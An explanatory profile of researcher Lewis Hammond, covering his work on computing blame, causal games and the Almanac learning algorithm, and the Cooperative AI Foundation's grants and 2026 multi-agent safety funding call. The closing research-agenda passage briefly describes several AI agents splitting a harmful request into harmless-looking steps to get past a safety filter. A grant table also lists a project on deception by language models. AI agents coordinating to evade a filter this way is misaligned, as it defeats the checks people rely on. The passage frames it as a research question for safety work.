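# Lewis Hammond: education, research and career at the Cooperative AI Foundation

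## Education at Warwick and Edinburgh, and early research on blame

Lewis Hammond is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems acting for different people affect one another. He is research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research on cooperation and AI. He held that post in September 2026, when the foundation's communications officer announced its first chief executive (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

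Hammond's University of Oxford profile lists a BSc in mathematics and philosophy from Warwick and an MSc in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh. In October 2018, he and his Edinburgh supervisor, Vaishak Belle, posted a paper on how a computer might learn to assign blame. By 2019 he had moved to Oxford, where he began a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. The Org, an online staff directory, dates his start as research director to January 2022 and also lists a period as acting executive director. He was still a student when he took the job, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, he lists himself as both research director and DPhil candidate.

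### Basic concepts

A *multi-agent system* is a setting in which several decision-makers, human or artificial, act and affect one another. Drivers at a junction form one, whether they are people or software. A *game* is a mathematical model of such a setting, in which each player's result depends on what all the players do. For example, two shops setting prices are in a game because each shop's takings depend on both prices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Everyone in a country driving on the left is an equilibrium, because no driver would gain by switching to the right alone, and everyone driving on the right is another.

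Many games are *mixed-motive settings*, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two fishing crews on the same lake both want the stock to last, but each wants the bigger catch. *Cooperative AI* is research on making AI systems better at helping people, machines and institutions reach jointly beneficial outcomes. It would include work on two scheduling assistants that must find a time that suits both their users. Each user is a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts.

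A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others, which can be used to work out what would happen if one of them changed. A gardener's model might contain rain, a sprinkler and a wet lawn. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside the model. For example, if the gardener turns the sprinkler on by hand, the lawn gets wet but the chance of rain does not change. Much of Hammond's doctoral work was about *causal games*, which are games represented as causal models, with variables for chance events, players' decisions and players' payoffs. A small causal game might include the weather, two farmers' choices about irrigation and the income of each farm.

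### Warwick, Edinburgh and Imandra

Hammond gave more detail about his training in a speaker's biography for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. At Warwick he worked with the philosopher Walter Dean. At Edinburgh, where Belle supervised his MSc, he was also a research assistant for Jacques Fleuriot. Before Oxford he worked as an intern on Imandra, which Imandra's *About Us* describes as an automated reasoning system for critical algorithms. Automated reasoning software draws conclusions by logical proof. A bank might use it to prove that a trading program can never place an order above a set limit.

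Logic, probability and moral philosophy all went into the paper with Belle.

### A definition of blame

To assess blame, a program needs a definition it can compute, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) supplied one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They based judgements of moral responsibility on whether the agent caused the outcome, how blameworthy the agent is for it, and whether the agent intended it. Hammond and Belle addressed only blameworthiness.

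Blameworthiness in this sense depends on what the agent believed before acting. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might work, expressed as a set of causal models, and has a utility function that scores how good each possible result would be. To judge an action *a* against an alternative *a′*, one intervenes in the models to set the action to each in turn and calculates the probability of the bad outcome. The difference, *d*, is how much higher that probability is under *a* than under *a′*, or zero if it is lower.

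That number alone would be too harsh. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Bob, who could have saved Tom by giving up his own life and did nothing. Compared with the sacrifice, doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death by 1, the most possible, yet few people would blame Bob. So the definition reduces blame when the alternative would have cost more:

blame for choosing *a* over *a′* = *d* × (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

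Here *c* is the expected cost of an action, which may be effort, time, distress or danger, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. If the alternative would have been no more costly than the agent's action, the fraction equals 1 and blame equals *d*. The overall score is the highest result from comparing *a* with every alternative.

In an invented example, a plant manager skips an inspection, which raises the probability of a leak from 0.2 to 0.7, so *d* is 0.5. The inspection would have cost 2 units more than skipping it, and *N* is 10. The fraction is (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8, and the manager's blame is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The same act would score 0.49 if *N* were 100 and 0.1 if *N* were 2.5. The result therefore depends heavily on *N*, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

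The score also applies to a particular outcome. In another of their cases, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would reduce the sixth person's probability of death to 0.2 but would not help the other five. An agent who does nothing bears no blame for the deaths of those five, who would have died anyway, while *d* for the sixth person's death is 0.8.

### Learning blame from records of decisions

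Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner used hand-built cases in which the probabilities and utilities were given. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) wanted to extract these from data and compute scores fast enough for systems that make split-second decisions. They did not change the definition. *Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2019) is a revised version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and a journal version followed in 2021.

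The system starts from a table of past decisions. Each row uses yes-or-no answers to record the circumstances, the person's choice and, where known, the outcome. The user can add logical rules that hold in every case, such as "nobody can be in two places at once".

The system uses the table to learn a *probabilistic sentential decision diagram*, a branching structure that holds a probability for every combination of answers the rules permit. Its advantage is that the time needed to look up a probability grows only in proportion to the diagram's size, whereas the same query can take impractically long in many other probabilistic models.

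There is a catch, because a diagram of this kind captures what tends to go with what, and blame concerns what an action brings about. If doctors give a drug mainly to very ill patients, those who take it may die more often than others even though the drug helps. Hammond and Belle deal with this through a standard result in causal inference, the *back-door criterion*, which in suitable conditions gives the effect of an intervention from observations alone:

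P(outcome | do(*a*)) = Σ P(outcome | *a*, *x*) × P(*x*)

The term do(*a*) marks an intervention, and the sum runs over all circumstances *x*. In the drug example, one finds the separate death rates among very ill and mildly ill patients who took the drug, then averages the two rates, weighting each by how common that condition is among all patients.

Calculating costs requires a utility function. The user can write one, or the system can estimate one from people's choices, assuming that the more people expect to gain from an option, the more often they choose it. In the 2018 version, this relationship was proportional, so people would choose an option with twice the expected utility twice as often. The 2019 version allowed other relationships in principle, but the working program kept the proportional one. The cost of an action is its expected utility with the sign reversed, so it covers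 everything in the utility function, not only effort or danger. The program then puts *d*, the costs and the user's choice of *N* into the formula. Hammond and Belle show that, if their assumptions hold, the scores equal those of the original definition.

### Three tests

Hammond and Belle tested the system on medical decisions, a management game and trolley problems, the thought experiments in which a runaway train will kill people unless someone diverts it. The table gives the size of each dataset and how well the learnt model fitted data kept out of training. Fit is measured as a log-likelihood, and numbers closer to zero are better.

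| Test | Records | Yes-or-no variables | Combinations the rules allow | Fit with rules | Fit without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer staging | 100,000 | 12 | 52 of 4,096 | −2.063 | −2.564 |
| Teamwork management | 7,446 | 21 | 4,800 of about 2.1 million | −5.457 | −5.556 |
| Trolley problems | 360 | 23 | 180 of about 8.4 million | −4.785 | −6.529 |

The logical rules helped every time, and they helped most where data were scarcest. They also made the diagrams smaller. A sum-product network, a rival type of model, fitted worse in all three tests.

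Hammond and Belle generated the synthetic lung cancer records from a published decision model, assuming that doctors usually follow its recommended strategy. The system recovered that strategy, giving the correct decision the highest probability at each step. It assigned the top utility, 1.000, to successful surgery on a patient whose cancer had not spread to the middle of the chest, and an average of 0.134 to cases in which the patient died. It gave a blame score of 0.013 to relying on a CT scan alone, which is more likely to raise a false alarm and lead to the wrong treatment, and 0.000 to relying on a more accurate surgical examination. This test checks that the system works, but it provides little evidence about real doctors because the strategy was built into the data.

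The teamwork data came from more than 1,000 people who played a game about allocating tasks to virtual workers and then reported how happy they were with the result. The data did not fit the assumption about utility well, because players did not clearly favour the strategies that left them happier. The learnt utilities were almost a copy of how often each outcome occurred. Hammond and Belle suggested that players had too few rounds to learn what worked, misreported their strategies, or had little influence on the result, and they still considered the assumption plausible in general. Any of these explanations may be right, but this was their only large set of real human choices, and the method did not recover what people wanted.

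For the trolley problems, they ran their own survey of 30 scenarios. Each scenario put one of six characters (a stranger, five people, a hundred people, a pet, a best friend or the respondent's family) on the main track and a different one on the side track. Respondents could do nothing, throw a switch that worked with probability 0.6, push whoever was on the side track in front of the train, which worked with probability 0.8, or sacrifice themselves to save everybody else. The survey collected 360 answers, equivalent to twelve people answering every scenario. The model's most probable choice matched the majority's in all 30 scenarios. The learnt utilities were also close to each character's survival rate, but the two authors admit that this comparison favours their method because the model had learnt partly from those rates.

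Some of the blame scores from this test make sense. Throwing the switch carried no blame for the deaths of five people on the main track when the alternative was doing nothing, and 0.307 when the alternatives included self-sacrifice. Other scores are harder to accept. In one scenario, a hundred people are on the main track and the respondent's family may be on the side track. As the probability that the family is there rose from 0.3 to 0.6, blame for their deaths after throwing the switch rose from 0.264 to 0.554. Blame should roughly double, as it did, but both scores are too high. The switch works only six times in ten, so throwing it kills the family with a probability of 0.18 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, and under the definition blame cannot exceed that probability. The scores are probably too high because too few respondents had thrown the switch in that scenario for the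 model to learn how often it fails.

### Limits and later work

The back-door step is sound only if the recorded circumstances include whatever directly influenced the decision. If a doctor acts on a patient's pallor but nobody records it, the calculated effect of the treatment will include effects of the illness. Real records of human decisions omit many such details, and Hammond and Belle had difficulty finding any suitable datasets.

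Speed is also a problem, because the method is meant for split-second use. Looking up one probability is quick, but a blame score adds up probabilities over combinations of circumstances, decisions and outcomes, and in the worst case each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. The three tests were manageable because their rules excluded nearly all combinations, as the table shows, but rules that strict may not hold on a street full of traffic.

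There is also no agreed correct answer to compare a blame score with. Hammond and Belle thought it might be impossible to measure correctness properly without an extensive survey of human opinion, so they checked only that blame was zero where it should be and moved in the expected direction elsewhere. In the later overview *Knowledge representation and acquisition for ethical AI*, Belle calls results of this sort preliminary but still recommends such models as a starting point.

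Work on the definitions has continued separately. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) also uses causal models, and counts an agent as responsible only if its action caused the outcome and it was in some way aware of the action's possible moral consequences. The blame score tests only for something like the second condition, so the plant manager gets 0.4 for a leak whether the missed inspection caused it or a lorry hit the pipe.

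All three tests apply to one decision-maker at a time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note in a footnote that a setting with several agents might need a separate action variable for each, and that the framework could allow for this. They do not examine how the agents would reason about one another, a problem Hammond took up at Oxford.

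## Doctoral research at Oxford on causal games and learning agents

Hammond's Foresight Institute biography lists Michael Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate and Julian Gutierrez as his Oxford supervisors. Wooldridge and Gutierrez work on rational verification, which uses logic to check how a system will behave if each agent in it pursues its own goals. They also supervised *A computational perspective on incentives in multi-agent systems* (Hyland, 2026), a thesis on how self-interest can lead to good outcomes. Abate had already helped develop ways of training a single agent to meet goals written in formal logic. Hammond worked with all three supervisors to extend this to several agents.

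Abate and Wooldridge also worked with Hammond on causal games, as did his fellow doctoral student James Fox, Tom Everitt of DeepMind and Ryan Carey of Oxford. Everitt and Carey had used causal diagrams to study the incentives of single agents. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, gave Hammond a doctoral studentship.

He was also a DPhil affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary research group at Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, according to its *FHI Final Report*. According to the book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy*, the institute announced its closure on 16 April 2024 in a statement that referred to growing administrative obstacles from the Faculty of Philosophy. Hammond's University of Oxford profile still listed the affiliation in December 2025.

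In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Hammond said he aimed to identify or induce particular properties of multi-agent systems at equilibrium. Causal games are mainly a tool for identifying these properties, while Almanac, a learning algorithm he published in 2021, was a way to induce them.

### From influence diagrams to causal games

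Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) explain their method in *Reasoning about causality in games* with a standard job-market example from economics. A firm uses an automated system to decide whether to hire a worker. The firm wants someone hard-working, but the system's only information is whether the applicant went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

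| Worker | University? | Payoffs if hired (worker, firm) | Payoffs if rejected (worker, firm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working | No | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy | No | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists usually draw such a game as a tree with a branch for every possible course of events, so the hiring decision appears four times. In 2001, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the more compact *multi-agent influence diagram*, in which each chance event, decision and payoff appears once and arrows show what depends on what. An arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when making it. The job market diagram has only five variables: the worker's temperament, the choice about university, the hiring decision and the two payoffs. The hiring decision has an arrow from the university choice but none from temperament, which the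 system cannot observe.

Some arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams may show only that two variables are correlated, which is enough for finding equilibria but not for working out what would happen if someone changed the game. In a causal game the arrows must be causal, so intervening on a variable can affect only variables downstream of it.

An ordinary influence diagram also leaves out how players' strategies depend on one another. Hammond and his co-authors therefore define a *mechanised* game, which adds a variable for each *decision rule*, the probability of each action in each situation the player might face. Further variables represent the probabilities and payoff rules for the rest of the game. In the job market, arrows run in both directions between the two decision rules, because the best hiring rule depends on who goes to university, and whether university is worthwhile depends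 on the hiring rule.

The modeller must also specify how players choose their rules. If each player's rule is a best response to the other's, the solutions of this game are its Nash equilibria. When half of all workers are hard-working, there are three kinds:

- Nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The worker's average payoff is 5.
- Half of the hard-working people go and no lazy people do. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others, and the worker's average payoff is 4.
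- Everyone goes and the firm hires them all, but it would hire at most 60% of non-graduates. The worker's average payoff is 3.5.

### Interventions with and without warning

Suppose the government makes university compulsory. The effect depends on whether the firm finds out before it sets its hiring rule.

In the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the firm never has to use its rule for graduates, so that rule might be to reject them all. If the worker is then made to go to university and the hiring rule stays the same, a hard-working person gets −1 and a lazy person −2, an average of −1.5. If the firm knows in advance that the worker has to go, it can infer that half of all graduates will be hard-working. Hiring a graduate then gives the firm an average payoff of 0.5, and rejecting one gives it −0.5, so it hires them all and the worker's average payoff is 3.5.

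Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *post-policy* if players cannot respond to it, and *pre-policy* if they know about it when choosing their strategies. The terms do not refer to the order in which the players move. In the mechanised game, a post-policy intervention sets the university choice itself and leaves both decision rules unchanged. A pre-policy intervention sets the worker's decision rule, and the effect spreads along an arrow to the firm's rule.

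Advance knowledge can also change what a degree signals. In another of their examples, a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this. The firm therefore can't infer temperament from a degree, so it hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff is 4.25. No equilibrium of the original game includes such a lottery, so nobody could have found this result just by watching how the original game was played.

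### What each kind of question requires

A prediction requires only an influence diagram with its probabilities and an assumption about how players choose their rules. If we learn that a worker went to university, we can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody goes. The worker's expected payoff is then either 4 or 3.5, depending on which of the other two kinds of equilibrium the players are in. Answers in causal games are often sets of possible values like this one. Questions about interventions also require the diagram's arrows to represent cause and effect.

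Counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different require a more detailed model that specifies exactly how each result came about. A *structural causal game* therefore puts all the randomness into separate background variables, so that everything else is fully determined by its causes. To answer a counterfactual question, one uses the observed facts to update the background variables, makes the change, and calculates what follows.

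For example, take a worker who did not go to university, in the equilibrium where half of the hard-working people go. Two thirds of those who don't go are lazy. If this worker had gone, the firm would have hired them, and they would have received 4 if hard-working and 3 if lazy, an average of about 3.33. The 2023 paper gives 3.5 as the only answer, which is correct only if nobody goes to university and the firm would have hired any graduate.

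When players choose at random, infinitely many mechanisms could produce the same probabilities, and these mechanisms can give different counterfactual answers. Hammond and his co-authors assume that a player's random choice in one situation reveals nothing about what they would have chosen in another. They must also decide how much of the original equilibrium to keep when the counterfactual changes a player's strategy. Their main method recalculates every decision rule, which is simple but can discard useful information. An appendix gives an alternative that keeps whatever the change could not have affected.

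The framework includes the causal models that earlier researchers used to define blame, the subject of Hammond's work at Edinburgh. But it assumes that every player knows the game's probabilities and payoffs, which may be unrealistic for AI systems built by competing companies. The range of answers can also be too wide to help with a decision. For example, if university becomes compulsory without warning, the worker's expected payoff could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on the equilibrium.

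### Ruling out empty threats

One way to narrow the range is to exclude implausible equilibria. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), Hammond, Fox and colleagues worked out how to do this for Koller and Milch's diagrams, before they gave the arrows a causal meaning.

In one of their examples, two self-driving taxis choose between an expensive hotel and a cheap one. Guests at the expensive hotel tip more, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for customers. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped before it chooses. In one Nash equilibrium, the second taxi's policy is to stop at the expensive hotel wherever the first stops, so the first does best to take the cheap one. But if the first taxi did stop at the expensive hotel, the second would get 3 by going to the cheap hotel and only 2 by sticking to its policy. The policy is therefore a *non-credible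 threat*, one that a rational player would not carry out.

Game theorists exclude such threats using *subgames*, parts of a game that one can solve separately. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The taxi game has three Nash equilibria in which no player chooses at random, and only one is subgame perfect.

In a game tree, a subgame must contain everything that follows from its starting point, and it cannot separate situations that a player can't tell apart. Some parts of a game that could be solved separately therefore don't count as subgames. Hammond and colleagues used the arrows in a game's diagram to find which variables matter to each decision. Their appendix includes a diagram with four smaller subgames, none of which appears in the tree.

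As a simpler case, the 2023 paper uses a version of the job market in which the firm cares whether a worker went to university but not whether they are lazy. The tree has no smaller subgames, because the hiring system still cannot see the worker's temperament. The diagram shows that temperament is irrelevant to the hiring decision, so one can analyse that decision separately.

Even if hiring a graduate always benefits the firm, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the firm's rule is to reject graduates, so nobody goes to university. The usual subgame test on the game tree cannot exclude this equilibrium. In the diagram, hiring after university is a subgame, and rejecting a graduate there would be a mistake, so the same test excludes the equilibrium.

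Hammond and his co-authors proved that every subgame in a tree has an equivalent in the matching diagram and that the Nash equilibria correspond, so using diagrams loses nothing important. They also adapted a second test, *trembling hand perfection*, under which a strategy must still be a best response when other players occasionally make mistakes. They applied it to two governments whose security software decides whether to launch a cyber-attack. There is a Nash equilibrium in which both attack and another in which neither does. Only mutual attack passes the test, because holding back gains a government nothing if the other also holds back, and leaves it worse off if the other attacks by mistake. Passing the test therefore does not show that an outcome is good for the players.

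Subgames also make equilibria easier to calculate. The team's free Python library solves the smallest subgames first and works backwards. This never takes more computation than solving the equivalent tree, and in many cases it is exponentially faster. Trees can be the better choice when different early moves lead to very different later decisions. If players forget what they knew earlier in the game, a subgame perfect equilibrium may not exist.

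### Almanac

At the same conference in May 2021, Hammond presented a second paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021). The paper described Almanac, a method for training a group of agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. It was the first such method to handle goals written in full linear temporal logic.

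*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". One could use it to require that a warehouse robot keep returning to its charger and never enter the loading bay. Ordinary rewards depend only on the current situation and action, so they are poorly suited to a goal that depends on everything the robot has done and will do.

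Almanac first converted each goal into an *automaton*, a simple machine that changes state as events occur. The agents satisfied the goal if the automaton passed through certain states, called accepting states, infinitely often. The agents then learned in a combined game, in which each state consisted of the state of their surroundings and the state of every automaton, and this gave them a memory. For example, if the goal was to collect a parcel and then deliver it, the automaton's state would record whether they had collected it yet.

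The agents received a reward of 1 whenever an automaton was in an accepting state. Most reinforcement learning discounts rewards according to how long they take to arrive, but Almanac reduced later rewards by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) only after each reward. A run that satisfied the goal was therefore worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, this comes to 10, while a run that reached an accepting state only three times would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The agents had no reason to choose a quick route that was more likely to fail. Hammond and colleagues proved that, if γ is close enough to 1, the strategies with the highest value also maximise the weighted sum

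*w*₁ × P(goal 1 is satisfied) + *w*₂ × P(goal 2 is satisfied) + …

where the weights *w* show how much each goal matters.

Without a discount at each step, however, agents can overestimate the value of going round a loop. Each position on the loop looks valuable because the next one does, even if the loop never leads to a reward. Almanac avoided this by updating its estimates only once it received a reward. It also learned a second set of estimates with ordinary discounting, and used them only to choose the faster of two equally reliable strategies.

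All the agents maximised the same weighted sum, so they formed a team. Almanac could balance several goals, but it did not handle players with their own interests, like the worker and the firm.

If each agent learns only its own strategy, the theory guarantees that the group approaches a local optimum, in which no agent could improve the total by changing its strategy alone. If every agent learns the strategy for the whole group and they share a source of random numbers, the group approaches the best result possible for the team, but this takes much more memory and computation. Both guarantees allow for an error that depends on how well the learning model can represent the strategies.

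The guarantees also require finitely many states and actions, and every state must be reachable from every other whatever strategies the agents use. A robot that could break beyond repair would violate the second condition. The guarantees apply only in the limit of unlimited training and give no indication of how long learning will take.

Hammond and his co-authors tested Almanac with limited training by comparing it with PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a complete model of a system. They generated ten random games for each combination of one to five agents, one or two goals, and sizes from 2 to 1,024 states. They trained Almanac for 5,000 episodes on each game, then used PRISM to calculate how far the result fell short of the best possible weighted sum.

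PRISM produced answers for 75 of the 100 combinations within its limits of 16 gigabytes of memory and twelve hours. The average shortfall per combination ranged from 0.01 to 0.54, with an overall mean of about 0.21. That is large on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to satisfying a goal 69% of the time when 90% was possible. The shortfall did not grow steadily with the size of the game. With one agent and one goal, it was 0.13 for 2 states and 0.19 for 512. The paper describes these experiments as preliminary, and 5,000 episodes were clearly not enough to get close to the optimum in most of the games.

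### Later work and the state of the doctorate

Hammond later returned to Almanac's method of ranking objectives, which puts reliability first and speed second. He co-authored the 2024 paper *Bounded robustness in reinforcement learning via lexicographic objectives*, where "lexicographic" refers to objectives ranked in this way.

His colleagues continued to develop causal games. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) returned to the question of whether players choose their strategies before or after learning of an intervention, and relaxed earlier limits on which interventions researchers could study. Fox also wrote his Oxford thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024), in this area. He now leads the AI safety science programme at the research funder Schmidt Sciences (Schmidt Sciences, *James Fox*).

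It is unclear whether Hammond has completed his doctorate. He said in December 2023 that he was finishing it, but in November 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, still described him as a DPhil candidate. By June 2026, it listed him only as an affiliate. No thesis by Hammond or announcement that he had received the degree had been found by December 2026.

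## Posts at the Cooperative AI Foundation since 2022

Hammond was a doctoral student when he took up each of his known posts at the Cooperative AI Foundation. The charity was new when he joined, and it had eleven staff in May 2026.

### The foundation and its money

The foundation grew out of a workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS conference and a paper from the same year, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and seven co-authors. They wanted AI researchers to study cooperation as a problem in its own right, including how machines could understand others, communicate, make binding commitments and support institutions.

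Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder, committed $15 million to the new charity. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, chairs its board of six trustees. The others are Dafoe and Thore Graepel, another of the paper's co-authors, who both work at Google DeepMind; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister; and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures.

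The foundation decides what to support by *importance*, *neglectedness* and *tractability*, criteria that a growing number of philanthropists use. Importance means how much a result could help advanced AI systems cooperate for everyone's benefit, which may differ from how important researchers in its own discipline consider it. Work is neglected if it probably won't happen without the foundation's support, and a problem is tractable if researchers can expect to make progress on it.

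The foundation looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its help. If five well-funded laboratories were already racing to prove the same theorem about bargaining, a grant to a sixth would achieve little, even if the theorem were important and within reach, because someone would soon prove it anyway. It is hard to check whether a grant has met this standard, since nobody can observe what the researchers would have done without the money.

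### Dating Hammond's posts

In 2021 Hammond was a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI. By March 2022 Clifton had posts both there and at the foundation.

The Org dates the start of Hammond's research directorship to January 2022 but gives no evidence. He was almost certainly at the foundation by June 2022, because he advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for a chief operating officer to help it grow, with a first application deadline of 23 June.

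Hammond's time as acting executive director, when he oversaw the foundation's strategy and operations, is harder to date. Biographies from the Foresight Institute and the Foresight Institute Radio podcast episode *Introduction to Cooperative AI* both describe him as acting executive director and a doctoral student, but neither is dated.

One version of Hammond's Effective Altruism Forum profile gives his title as acting executive director and shows the 2022 job advert and two comments. Another version gives his title as research director and shows the same advert and a third comment, so it is probably later. Hammond was also calling himself research director in December 2023. He therefore probably served as acting executive director at some point between mid-2022 and late 2023. The exact dates are unknown, as is whether he did both jobs at once.

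### Grants

As research director, Hammond co-leads research, grant-making and strategy, according to The Org. His part in the grants is hard to separate from his colleagues'. Cecilia Elena Tilli, the associate director for research and grants, and Rebecca Eddington, the grants and events officer, signed the foundation's list of awards. The project descriptions do not mention Hammond.

In December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed twelve grants, which add up to $2,722,119, £176,370 and €172,000. These were the five largest:

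| Recipients | University | Amount | Period | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | A laboratory for the theory of cooperation between machines |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–2025 | How people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | Negotiation and deception by language models |
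| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman | Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–2026 | Measuring how cooperative AI agents are |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner | Washington | $293,574 | 2024–2026 | How self-interested agents develop cooperative norms |

Conitzer's grant helped him set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. Its researchers work on the decision theory and game theory that machines would need to cooperate, and on how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. The lab also runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme. The grant period began in 2021, before Hammond's reported start as research director, so he probably had no part in the original award. The Org lists research at Carnegie Mellon among his other experience.

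Two of the recipients, Kleiman-Weiner and Joseph Halpern of Cornell, had written the definition of blame that Hammond used at Edinburgh. Halpern received $123,682 to develop a definition of intention. The project includes intentions shared by a group, and ways for agents to signal their intentions and punish unreliable signals.

Three recipients, Conitzer, Jaques and Jakob Foerster of Oxford, are among the foundation's seven advisers. Foerster's laboratory received £166,370 to hire its first postdoctoral researcher. It is unclear whether the three were advisers when they received the money. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it makes independent judgement of proposals more important.

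By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had published details of five more grants, worth a total of $364,681, £74,344 and 1,012,830 Swedish kronor, and had made four others it had not yet described. Some of the new projects were well outside machine learning. For example, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received money to study how interactions between AI agents might threaten international security, and a Harvard project is testing whether AI can help front-line negotiators in humanitarian crises.

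### Students and contests

The foundation also supports doctoral students. It chose 16 fellows from 150 applications in the first round (Tilli, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, 2025). One was Rachel Freedman (Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow*, 2024). The foundation took on another 14 for 2026.

Applications for a third round close on 20 December 2026. Fellows will receive $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but this time the foundation will not pay tuition fees or living costs.

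The selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* favour problems in which agents have different objectives, because the foundation thinks these cause the most important failures of cooperation. Work on agents that share one goal is much less likely to score highly. Hammond's Almanac algorithm, which trained agents as a team, might have scored poorly on these criteria, while his work on causal games would fit them better.

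The foundation has held a summer school every year since at least 2024, when it ran its second one. That year 74% of attendees said the school had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. This is encouraging, but people who apply are already interested in the field, and motivation just after an event may not last. Tilli acknowledges that many of the foundation's projects will take years to show results, so her impact report mostly covers activities and the reasons for them. The activities in 2024 included £657,000 in new grants.

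In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $134,175 for a contest based on Melting Pot, a set of test environments for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents had to adapt to unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive settings that tested their ability to coordinate, bargain and enforce agreements. The contest attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes.

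The Concordia Contest followed at NeurIPS in 2024, with 197 participants and 878 submissions. Its agents used language models and interacted in words through Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library. This allows tests closer to how people deal with one another. For example, an agent might have to haggle with a trader it has never met.

### The 2026 funding call

Hammond's name is on the foundation's largest funding announcement, published on 11 June 2026. The foundation offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, roughly three times the value of its first twelve listed grants. Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The partners did not say in their announcements how much each would contribute. Google DeepMind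 and the foundation already had close ties through Dafoe and Graepel.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, one organisation now usually runs a whole team of agents and can change any of them, but the partners expect more settings in which agents work for different principals. For instance, a customer's shopping agent might deal with a shop's sales agent and a bank's fraud detector, and nobody would control all three. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) adds that most safety tests examine models in isolation, so they could miss behaviour that appears only when many agents interact.

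The $10 million would fund projects lasting one or two years. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or between $300,000 and $1 million for a more ambitious project. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply. Companies could take part but not lead a project, and independent researchers would need a suitable non-profit to manage the grant.

Schmidt Sciences manages the call. It usually funds long projects one year at a time and renews the funding only if they make good progress. Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers also consider whether commercial interests are likely to solve the problem anyway, which resembles the foundation's usual test of neglectedness.

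The research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* has four parts:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds.** Researchers need safe, repeatable simulations in which many advanced agents use realistic tools and memory over long periods. Running large numbers of the best models is expensive, so one question is whether smaller models trained to imitate them would behave similarly enough.
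- **The science of agent networks.** This covers how the traits of individual agents affect a whole population, and whether groups can do dangerous things that no member can do alone. For example, a safety filter might block a harmful request, but several agents could split it into steps that each look harmless.
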